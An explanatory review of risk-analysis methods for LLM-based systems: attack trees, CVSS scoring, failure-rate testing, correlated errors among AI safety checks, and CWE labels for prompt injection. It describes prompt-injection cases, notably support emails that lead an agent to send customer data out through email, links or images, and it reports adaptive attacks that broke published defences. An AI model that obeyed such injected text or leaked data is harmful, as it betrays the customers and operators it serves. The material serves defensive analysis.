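The theft of customer data starts with an instruction in a support email. A customer needs little skill to write such an instruction, and the agent has to read support emails to do its job, so Van hamme and colleagues rate the manipulation of the model as High. They also rate getting the data out as High, because the agent has several ways to send information. The impact is High too, so the risk gets the maximum score of 9.

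A network sandbox runs the agent's commands in a container without internet access. This blocks direct transfers from those commands, but the agent's email and chat functions run outside the container. Data could still leave in an email or through links and images in the agent's chat replies. At least one vector therefore remains High, and the risk stays at 9.

Two more controls are necessary to reduce it. An allow-list restricts whom the agent may email, and output sanitising removes or rewrites web addresses that could carry data out in a reply. With both in place, all the remaining vectors for getting data out are rated Low and the risk falls to 3. The model is still as easy to manipulate, but the attacker no longer has an easy way to receive the records.

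| Scenario | Threat source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only role | Low | 3 |
| Database overloaded | Competitor | None | High | 9 |
| Database overloaded | Competitor | Limits on queries | Low | 3 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | None | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Network sandbox | High | 9 |
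| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Sandbox, email allow-list, output sanitising | Low | 3 |

Each database scenario needs its own remedy. A read-only role does not stop a query that reads enough data to slow the database for everyone, and a time limit on queries does not stop a quick update that cancels the wrong bookings.

The risk of data theft stays at 9 until the last easy route for getting data out is closed, so a team that adds one control at a time will see no progress at first. In MATRA, the analyst therefore also looks at the full attack surface, which is the set of all feasible vectors. The sandbox does help by that measure, because it removes some of the vectors.

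### A healthcare assistant scored with CVSS

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) replace MATRA's three-point ratings with numbers from an established standard. They model an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application receives the questions, and an orchestrator, the software that plans and assigns tasks, passes them to a language model. The orchestrator can also use patient records and outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

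The analysis uses a separate attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access to those records. Every attack path is a sequential AND of preconditions and execution. The preconditions give the attacker a foothold, such as control of a user's account, and the execution is the attack that the foothold makes possible. Harm is assigned to the goal at the root, so the same foothold can appear in several trees without double-counting its consequences.

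The scores come from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. One part of a CVSS score, exploitability, describes how easy a flaw is to exploit. It multiplies the weights of four metrics by a constant:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity
                      × privileges required × user interaction
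```

| Metric | Easiest for the attacker | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: how close the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network: 0.85 | Adjacent network: 0.62; local access: 0.55; physical access: 0.20 |
| Attack complexity: need for special conditions | Low: 0.77 | High: 0.44 |
| Privileges required beforehand | None: 0.85 | Low: 0.62; high: 0.27 |
| Action by another user | Not needed: 0.85 | Needed: 0.62 |

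For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar flaw in the CVE list, a public register of flaws in named products, and use that flaw's published metrics. If several entries fit, they use the easiest to exploit. An OR node takes the highest exploitability among its children, and an AND or SAND node takes the lowest.

The prompt-injection branch under the goal of interfering with medical procedures shows how the scoring works. The tree lists five ways to control what reaches the model, with exploitability scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest is to take over a user's machine, so the preconditions score 3.89. The attacker can then inject an instruction directly or through an outside source. Both options score 3.89, and so does the whole path.

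Nagaraja and Bahsi assume a high impact on integrity, with a weight of 0.56, and none on confidentiality or availability. Multiplying this weight by 6.42, as CVSS specifies, gives an impact score of 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounding up to one decimal place gives a base score of 7.5, which is High on the CVSS scale.

### What a set of defences changes

In this model, a defence changes one or more of the metrics. Multi-factor authentication, for example, raises the privileges an attacker needs. One portfolio strengthens all five preconditions:

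| Way to control the prompt | Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | Multi-factor authentication and short-lived sessions | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Hijacked machine | Sessions tied to a particular device | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Malicious authorised user | Permissions limited by role | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Stolen session or access key | Keys with narrow permissions | 2.07 | 0.90 |
| Intercepted web session | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 2.22 | 1.62 |

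The highest value is now 1.62. The portfolio also affects the execution step, because Nagaraja and Bahsi rate its complexity as low if most preconditions have low complexity, and as high otherwise. After the changes, three of the five preconditions have high complexity, so the execution step's value falls from 3.89 to 2.22. Using the lower value, 1.62, the base score becomes 5.3, or Medium.

Tying sessions to a device, without the other four measures, lowers the score only to 6.5, because the attacker can switch to a hijacked account or act as a malicious user. Filtering and separating the text that reaches the model, while leaving the preconditions alone, lowers it to 5.9. This requires less effort than strengthening all the preconditions, with the effort for each measure ranked from 1 to 4.

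The largest portfolio adds human approval for high-impact actions to the five precondition measures. This lowers the execution step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the preconditions already score 1.62, so the path stays at 1.62 and the base score at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help engineers avoid duplicating a reduction they already have. They still recommend human approval as a safeguard.

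By contrast, the booking platform's reviewer prevented three quarters of the harmful writes in the fault tree's invented figures, however reliable the model was. The CVSS calculation counts only the hardest step, so adding a second barrier that is no stronger than the first doesn't change the score. An engineer who relied on the score alone could remove the human approval and see no difference.

The model also leaves out defences that work after an attack succeeds. Logging, alerts and frequent key replacement can shorten an intrusion and limit the damage, but Nagaraja and Bahsi do not let them affect exploitability, because these measures do not make it harder for an attack to succeed once.

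### Testing the scores

The exploitability of 3.89 looks like a measurement, but it is the highest value that the formula can give:

```
8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
```

With the impact fixed at 3.60, a path to any of the three goals can score at most 7.5, which happens when every metric is at its easiest setting. Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5, including prompt injection, tampering with the model and overloading the orchestrator. The scoring therefore cannot rank most of the attacks before anyone adds defences.

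The scoring rules make this outcome likely. The analyst takes the most exploitable matching CVE entry for each leaf, then the most exploitable leaf under each OR node, so one leaf with the maximum score is enough to give the whole set of preconditions that score.

If the required steps are equally easy, taking the lowest value at an AND node gives the same score however many steps there are. A path with ten steps at 3.89 scores 3.89, the same as a path with one. In Schneier's cost tree, each extra step would add to the attacker's expense. If each of ten independent steps had a 90% chance of success, an attacker would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

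| What the analyst calculates | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of independent failures | P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | P(A) × P(B) |
| Attacker's cost, in Schneier | Lowest | Sum |
| Likelihood rating, in Van hamme and colleagues | Highest | Lowest |
| Exploitability, in Nagaraja and Bahsi | Highest | Lowest |

If the ratings stood for probabilities, the rules in the last two rows would err in opposite directions. Taking the highest value would tend to understate the danger from many alternatives, because the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is never lower than the chance of the best one, and is usually higher. Taking the lowest value would tend to overstate the danger from a long sequence, because the chance of meeting every requirement is never higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one, and is usually lower.

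Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. If an attacker can try five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, scoring only the best route gives 20%, but an attacker who tries all five has a 67% chance. When an attack has requirements that depend on each other, using the lowest value can be nearly right. An attacker who controls the agent through an injected instruction may need to do little more to get the data out, so multiplying the two chances as if they were independent would underestimate the chance of theft.

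For accidents, the OR formula from the fault tree is a better rule than taking the highest value, which MATRA uses for both attacks and accidents. The highest value suits attacks because an attacker looks for the easiest route, but a model that drops a condition from a query isn't choosing a route. If three separate kinds of mistake each occur in 1 of 500 requests, the chance of a mistake is close to 3 in 500, while the highest value is only 1 in 500.

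The healthcare study's majority rule for complexity causes a different problem, because it depends on preconditions that the attacker may never use. Four of the five preconditions for prompt injection start with low complexity. If an analyst found three more, all of high complexity, the count would be four against four. A tie counts as high, so the execution step's score would fall to 2.22 and the base score from 7.5 to 5.9. The system would look safer even though the attacker had three more ways in. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the treatment of ties conservative, but counting a tie as high complexity lowers the score.

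The steps in the tree also have to be connected correctly. In the prompt-injection branch, the attacker must meet one of the five preconditions before injecting an instruction through an outside source. The malicious customer in MATRA's example doesn't have to meet any of them. The agent reads customers' emails as part of its work, so the customer needs no hijacked account or stolen key. If outside content can reach the healthcare assistant in the same way, that route belongs on a separate branch. Because the study rates indirect injection as easy, that branch would still score 7.5 with all five defences in place.

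The two methods also place the ordinary software flaw at different points. In the healthcare branch, the flaw comes before the model's error and gives the attacker access to the prompt. The branch has no separate node for the rights that the assistant can use once the injection succeeds. MATRA requires an objective for the harmful action or the theft of data, so the analyst has to consider those rights. MATRA's structure is more useful for failures like the one in the booking database, where the dangerous flaw comes after the model.

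### How well CVSS separates attacks on language models

A broader test of the scoring standard had already raised doubts. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, and scored them with CVSS and three other systems. They had three language models propose the ratings, averaged them and checked the reasoning by hand.

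Most CVSS metrics varied little between the attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56, and most attacks needed no privileges and no action by another user. Only attack complexity varied much within each type of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that language models need their own scoring systems, with factors such as an attack's success rate and the spread of misinformation.

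The evidence is somewhat weaker because the raters were language models. One misapplied the user interaction metric until a person corrected it. The raters closely reproduced human scores for a small set of known software flaws, but those scores were public and may have been in the models' training data. The finding about the attack vector is less doubtful, because people usually reach an online model through a network.

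Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that CVSS can distinguish better between whole attack paths than between isolated attacks, because a path includes the surrounding components. Their own baseline scores do not support this, since the 15 paths have only three different scores (5.9, 6.5 and 7.5). In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study, the eight prompt-injection attacks alone have six, from 5.9 to 9.3.

Part of that wider range comes from metrics that the healthcare study holds constant. Two of the eight attacks have ratings that differ only in scope, which records whether an attack affects anything beyond the flawed component, yet one scores 8.2 and the other 9.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi fix scope at "unchanged" and give each goal only one kind of impact, which makes their calculations easier to compare but removes differences that CVSS can express.

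Their reply is more convincing about the trees than about the numbers. Prompt injection and orchestrator errors both score 7.5, but the tree links prompt injection to compromised user machines and weak prompt safeguards, and orchestrator errors to missing integrity checks and poor data separation. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn against treating equal scores as equal risks and recommend using the numbers mainly to compare a path before and after a defence is added. Even that comparison depends on the rules for combining scores, as the human approval step showed.

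The study also acknowledges that CVSS version 3.1 has no direct way to represent some problems of language-model services, such as prompts that run up costs or agents that call tools in an endless loop. It approximates these with the existing metrics, which pushes different attacks towards the same score. It suggests trying version 4.0, which describes an attack's requirements in more detail.

### Judgement and missing branches

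Both methods leave important decisions to the analyst. Van hamme and colleagues say that MATRA's likelihoods are expert judgements. They use only three levels to avoid false precision, record a rating for every node so that others can challenge it, and suggest improving the ratings with results from attack tests or operating logs. In the healthcare study, somebody still has to decide which known flaw resembles each step, so the decimals are less objective than they look. Where no CVE entry matches a new kind of attack, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapt the metrics of a similar flaw and document their reasons. They designed the method for early development, when engineers have little evidence about how the finished system will behave.

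Some nodes are lasting properties of the system rather than attack steps. "No limit on the number of queries" is one, like the booking agent's write access, and an engineer can check whether it is true. Giving it an exploitability score from a flaw in another product replaces that fact with an estimate about a different system.

Neither study claims a complete list of attacks. Van hamme and colleagues say that a tree can contain only what the analyst knows and the threat catalogues list, though its layers make it easier to see which scenarios a newly discovered technique affects. In their example, the agent's browser, like its email function, runs outside the network sandbox. The email allow-list and the sanitising of chat replies do not restrict the browser, so the risk of data theft falls to 3 only if the browser offers no easy way to send data out or another control covers it.

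Schneier advised giving the finished tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest that language models could propose missing preconditions and defences for people to check. If the analyst forgets an easier alternative under an OR node, the system looks safer than it is. Leaving out a requirement under an AND node can make it look more dangerous.

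## Putting a probability on the model's part

The calculation for the booking database used an invented figure, 1 wrong query in 500 write requests. To get a real figure, an analyst has to run the model on many requests and count the failures. The resulting rate is meaningful only if the analyst also states the definition of failure, the mix of inputs and the version of the model.

### What the number counts

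The definition of failure should match the event in the tree. In Dong and colleagues' example of a traffic-light classifier, labelling a red light green is a safety failure, while other mistakes only affect performance. In the booking tree, the analyst should count queries that would cancel paid bookings, but not those that stop with an error message.

The failure rate can change a lot depending on how failure is defined. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent's proposed action may run. The test set included 560 actions that a check should block. One language model acting as a check missed 1.4% of them if passing an action to a person counts as catching it, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure applies only where someone reviews the actions the model passes to them.

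Engineers call the mix of inputs the operational profile. For the booking agent, it would give the share of write requests that are cancellations, the shares that are date changes and refunds, and how complicated the requests are.

The version includes the prompt and the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recorded whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused each prompt in 20 runs. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time. One run per prompt can still give a fair average over many prompts, but it is less reliable for identifying which prompts the model usually gets wrong.

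### What a clean test can show

Suppose that the model makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

By the rule of three, an analyst who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

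| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Failures per day at that rate, with 1 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a million failures daily.

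Even the booking platform, with 40 write requests a week, needs a larger test than that. If the reviewer misses 1 wrong query in 4, the yearly chance of an incident could still be as high as 41% after a clean test of 3,000 requests. The 5% limit in the fault tree calculation allowed about 1 wrong query in 10,000, and it would take 30,000 clean trials to support that rate. The developer would need more than 14 years to send that many requests.

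*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing by testing alone that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs takes roughly three billion tests, even if none fails. The paper also considers proving part of the program's behaviour first and testing only the rest, which cuts the number of tests by a factor of 100 if the proof covers 99% of the inputs. This approach suits the ordinary code around a model better than the model itself.

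A test result with no failures also applies only to the system that was tested. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated descriptions into an engineering notation, and software returned faulty output to them for repair. Only 309 of the 604 cases conformed to the notation's rules on the first attempt, but all of them eventually did, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for that mix of prompts and models. This bound describes the model and the repair loop together, so an analyst who assigned it to the model's node alone would greatly underestimate the model's failure rate. The bound also covers only conformance, and output that conforms can still be wrong, as the faulty booking query was even though it followed the rules of SQL.

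The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose testers write 50 booking requests and vary the names and dates to get 3,000. If the model's success depends only on the underlying request, they have run only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%.

Failures do cluster in this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7, so a test that left out 2/7 would have missed most of them.

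Clustering can also reduce the number of test runs needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues search for the inputs that fail most often, test those more heavily, and then reweight the results to match the original mix of inputs. In the best case, this took 1/156 as many runs as ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. The reweighting requires a known mix of inputs, so it can be used when a template generates the inputs but not when they come from live users.

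Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures instead. They measure the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to distinguish a 5% annual risk from a 40% one. The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt.

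### When the inputs or the model change

A change in the mix of requests can change a model's average error rate even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, 1 booking request in 10 was complicated. If that share rises to 3 in 10, the average error rate doubles from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. To recalculate the average, an analyst needs a separate error rate for each type of request.

Dong and colleagues note that developers may collect balanced data so that a model performs well on every category, but that such data does not show how often each category occurs in use. They suggest weighting the data to match expected use and updating the estimate as live inputs arrive.

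Yang's results show how much a check's miss rate can vary with the actions it is tested on. One check, a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action, missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections and 53% in a third. The rules' developers had tuned them on the first collection and added rules when the second exposed gaps. The third covered cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target. No attacker was involved, and anyone who had tested only on the first two collections would have expected far fewer misses on the third.

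A new model version can change the rate just as much. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But the older model wrongly stopped or questioned 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one, so the update reduced false alarms but increased misses. Test conditions also mattered. In an earlier collection, which the operator had recorded as using Sonnet 4.6 too, the model missed 38 dangerous actions and raised only 6 false alarms.

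Changing the prompt alone can have a similar effect. A DeepSeek model missed 5 of the 87 dangerous actions in the third collection when it saw only the actions, and none when the prompt also included a person's description of each one.

Developers may not notice that the model version has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. The substitutions were concentrated in the third collection, so their effect could have been mistaken for an effect of the inputs.

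In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call for new estimates from fresh runs after any change of model. By that standard, 30,000 trials of the old version without a failure are no evidence about the new one. The team could reuse the test set but would have to run the new version on it.

### When an attacker adapts

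In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used considerable computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

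The original figures may have been correct for the attacks in the original tests, but they did not predict how well each defence would work against an attacker who had studied it. The 90% is not a frequency for a fault tree either, because Nasr and colleagues studied whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how often real attackers try.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, similarly found that the failure rate depends on the attacker. A model that screens prompts and responses let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another, even though the second kind had only a thirtieth of the search budget. The protected model, Vicuna-7B, is old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

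Repetition also helps the attacker. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a tester has only a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 attempts fail in a row. An attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts therefore has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

For the injected instruction in the booking tree, an analyst can avoid guessing a rate by assuming that the injection succeeds and calculating what follows. The agent has write access, so only the reviewer can stop the harmful query. A miss rate of 1 in 4 for honest mistakes may be too low here, because an attacker can try to make the query look routine.

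### When protections fail together

Reliability engineers often describe common cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the others too. For two checks that each fail with probability q:

```
P(both fail) = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²
```

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each check fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the result is very different:

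```
0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108
```

Both checks now fail together about 1 time in 900. Almost all of that rate comes from the shared term, so adding a third check with the same weakness would only lower it to about 1 in 1,000. With three independent checks, it would be 1 in a million.

The formula assumes that the checks are equally reliable. For checks with different failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed use the correlation ρ between their failures:

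```
P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

With both probabilities at 1 in 100 and a correlation ρ of 0.1, this formula gives 0.00109, nearly the same as before. The values of β and ρ have to come from tests that run both checks on the same inputs.

Yang ran such tests on the 560 dangerous actions, counting an action passed to a person as caught.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
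|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models let through almost five times as many actions as they would have if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.46. Both were Anthropic models, but Yang found no clear advantage in combining models from different companies.

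The text rules and the language model shared about as many misses as independence would predict, but there were only seven shared misses, and Yang does not claim to have established independence. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the misses of such pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Independence is also of limited use when one check is weak, because rules that miss half of the dangerous actions still let through about half of those the other check misses.

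Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards around a single model. In every case where their data were conclusive, more attacks passed the combined safeguards than predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. The combination also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

A shared design weakness is one possible explanation for such results. Another is that some inputs, like the complicated booking requests, are harder for every check. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on the measure. The explanation doesn't change the probability in the tree, but it matters for the remedy. Replacing one check with a different model may do little if both do badly on the same requests.

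### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

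On the first leaderboard, the pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13%. On the second, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture. Using a more accurate model as a reviewer may therefore mean fewer reviewer errors, but a larger share of them may match the errors of the model being reviewed.

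Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If an answer key contains mistakes, models that agree on the right answer are also counted as sharing an error. The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. The fault tree needs the probability that the second model is wrong when the first is.

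The finding still matters when the reviewer is a model, because a model that would have written the same faulty query is likely to approve it. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate ones scored too high, because the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap in errors on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

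### Intervals, ranks or structure

Some researchers would still assign a probability to the model's failure. Dong and colleagues argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so showing that the probability of failure is below a limit is more useful than trying to show that it is zero. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where they are achievable, but consider probabilities the right target for a whole agent because both the model and its surroundings are uncertain.

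They also show how to combine probabilities without assuming independence. If a system is safe only when three layers all work, and each works 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, however the failures are related. If the failures overlap, the system is safe more often, because fewer occasions have any failure. But when harm requires every redundant check to fail, overlap makes harm more likely. If two checks each fail 1 time in 100, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100.

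Such ranges can be very wide. Suppose the booking model makes 6 mistakes in 3,000 test requests, and the reviewer misses 10 of 40 wrong queries the testers planted. The central estimates are still 1 in 500 and 1 in 4, but the 95% intervals run from about 1 in 1,360 to 1 in 230 for the model and from 13% to 41% for the reviewer. The annual incident probability is 18% using the two low ends and 98% using the two high ends, compared with 65% using the central estimates.

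That range is still useful if the owner's limit is 5%, because even the low end is far above it. If the limit were 50%, the test would not show whether it was met. The range covers only sampling error in the two tests. It leaves out the effects of an attacker, a change of model, and any difference between planted and real mistakes, so an analyst who presents it as the whole uncertainty understates the uncertainty.

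A team can instead avoid probabilities and use ranks, as MATRA does with its three levels, or use only the structure of the tree. A rank is easier to justify when there is little data, and it is enough for deciding what to fix first. But ranks hide differences that matter at scale. A team might reasonably rate both 1 failure in 500 and 1 in 20,000 as "Low", yet at a million requests a day the first means 2,000 failures a day and the second 50. A developer also cannot use ranks to work out how reliable the model must be to keep the whole system within a limit.

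The tree's structure remains valid when the model's error rate changes. The booking tree has the same cut sets whether the model errs once in 500 requests or once in 50,000. But the structure alone cannot show how effective a safeguard is, because a reviewer who catches 99% of wrong queries looks the same in the tree as one who catches 10%.

The tree's structure can also hide a common cause, because two checks appear as separate events even if they run on the same model. The analyst can correct this without any numbers by adding the shared cause as its own basic event, such as "the model and the reviewer misread the request in the same way". With the write access in place, that event alone is enough to cancel the paid bookings.

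## Recording the failure as a chain of weaknesses

Fault trees and attack trees describe one system in detail. A standard name makes it easier for developers of other systems to compare a flaw with their own, and CWE supplies such names. The organisation that publishes a CVE record usually labels it with one or more CWE numbers. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of CWE came out on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses.

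### Chains and composites

CWE can record a combination of flaws as a chain or a composite. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for another. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* calls the first weakness primary and the second resultant. The primary weakness's entry has a CanPrecede link to the resultant one, and CanFollow is the reverse link.

The classic example is MITRE's *CWE-680*, in which an integer overflow leads to a buffer overflow. A program multiplies the number of images by 10,000 bytes to calculate how much memory to reserve. It stores the total in 32 bits, so a total above about 4.29 billion starts again from zero. For 430,000 images, the program needs 4.3 billion bytes but reserves only about 5 million, enough for 503 images. When it stores the rest, it writes outside the memory it reserved. The wrong total (CWE-190) is the primary weakness, and the write outside the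 reserved memory (CWE-119) is the resultant one.

In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at the same time, and the composite's entry has a Requires link to each of them. MITRE's *CWE-61* describes a composite that involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker puts a symbolic link in place of a program's temporary file, so when the program opens that file, it changes a different one. The composite requires predictable names, badly synchronised use of a shared resource, a name that can come to refer to the wrong object, and wrong permissions. Removing any of the four eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

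A composite therefore resembles a minimal cut set in a fault tree, except that it contains only weaknesses. The booking agent's write access could belong to a composite, but the reviewer's approval of one wrong query could not, because it is an event rather than a lasting defect.

MITRE has entries for only three named chains and four composites, and the other chains exist only as links between entries. MITRE discourages labelling real vulnerabilities with CWE-680, because labelling each weakness separately is more precise. It allows CWE-61 as a label but still recommends looking for the weaknesses behind it. A CVE record for a compound failure should therefore have several labels, but it lists them without showing which weakness led to which.

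Separate labels can also make one problem look like two. As MITRE points out, one code scanner may report the primary weakness in a chain while another reports the resultant weakness elsewhere in the code, and both reports are correct.

### Untrusted text in the prompt

MITRE added CWE-1427 to the catalogue in November 2024. It applies when a product builds a prompt from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's instructions. Analysts may use the entry to label real vulnerabilities, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. MITRE classifies the entry as a child, or more specific form, of CWE-77 (command injection).

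*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, as copied in GCVE's vulnerability database, gives the example of a web tool that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The tool inserts two entry numbers into a prompt. A user adds an instruction after the second number, and the model writes a pirate poem about a parrot. The developer can fix this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits.

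That fix works because a valid entry number has a fixed form. A support email to the booking platform has no fixed form, so no simple pattern separates a customer's question from an injected instruction. The entry nevertheless rates cleaning user-controlled input as highly effective, which looks optimistic given that Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they attacked.

It is also unclear whether an instruction in a support email belongs under CWE-1427. That entry's description warns about untrusted text from outside sources, but the labelling advice in CIRCL's copy suggests that a different entry may be needed when a prompt includes third-party content that the product should not have trusted, so two careful analysts could label the same attack differently. In a November 2026 record for a coding tool, the publisher used both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting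 untrusted data along with trusted data.

### Unchecked output

CWE-1426 applies when a product uses a generative AI component and doesn't adequately check that the component's output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy. MITRE's *CWE-1426* notes that the impact depends on the access the tools have, and recommends running the model in an untrusted or unprivileged space.

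This is the closest CWE entry to the flaw in the booking case, where nothing could stop a valid write query from running. But in version 4.17 of the catalogue, from April 2025, MITRE discouraged using it to label real vulnerabilities. That advice appears to still apply, since it remains in GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a copy of the April 2026 version, and MITRE lists no changes to the advice for version 5.0.

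MITRE gives two reasons. The entry may change as researchers come to understand these weaknesses better, and people often misinterpret it. It covers only the validation of output, so it may attract other problems with AI output, and prompt injection is an attack that can exploit many different weaknesses. Analysts should look for a familiar weakness underneath. MITRE suggests three, without claiming that the list is complete:

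| Situation | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| Most cases in which an attacker adds instructions to a model's input or output | CWE-77, command injection |
| Model output goes directly to software that executes code | CWE-94, code injection |
| The product should have encoded or escaped the output | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping |

MITRE compares many prompt-injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores hostile text and later uses it in a query. With prompt injection, the hostile text passes through the model before it reaches an ordinary injection flaw. A developer repairing the software needs to know that it executes untrusted text, and the repair may be the same whether that text came from a web form or a model.

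The few records labelled CWE-1426 also support the worry about misinterpretation. In July 2026, GCVE listed three, all published after MITRE's April 2025 advice. One concerns GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, where inadequate checks on AI output let an attacker bypass a security feature. Another concerns the team chat product Mattermost, which failed to restrict the domains that its AI plugin could contact. In the third, Mattermost failed to enforce access permissions on the Agents plugin, which let users find out when others had read a channel. The description of this third flaw mentions no AI output, so the label looks wrong.

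### What the substitute labels lose

Replacing CWE-1426 with CWE-94 keeps the downstream code injection flaw on record, but the label no longer shows that the code came from a language model. Anyone who wants to count failures that pass through AI components then has to read the descriptions.

The substitutes also fit attacks better than honest mistakes. The formal definitions of CWE-77 and CWE-94 concern special elements that change the intended command or code, and CWE-116 concerns bad encoding that breaks a message's structure. The booking query has no hostile elements and its structure is sound, so of these entries only the discouraged one describes the failure to check it.

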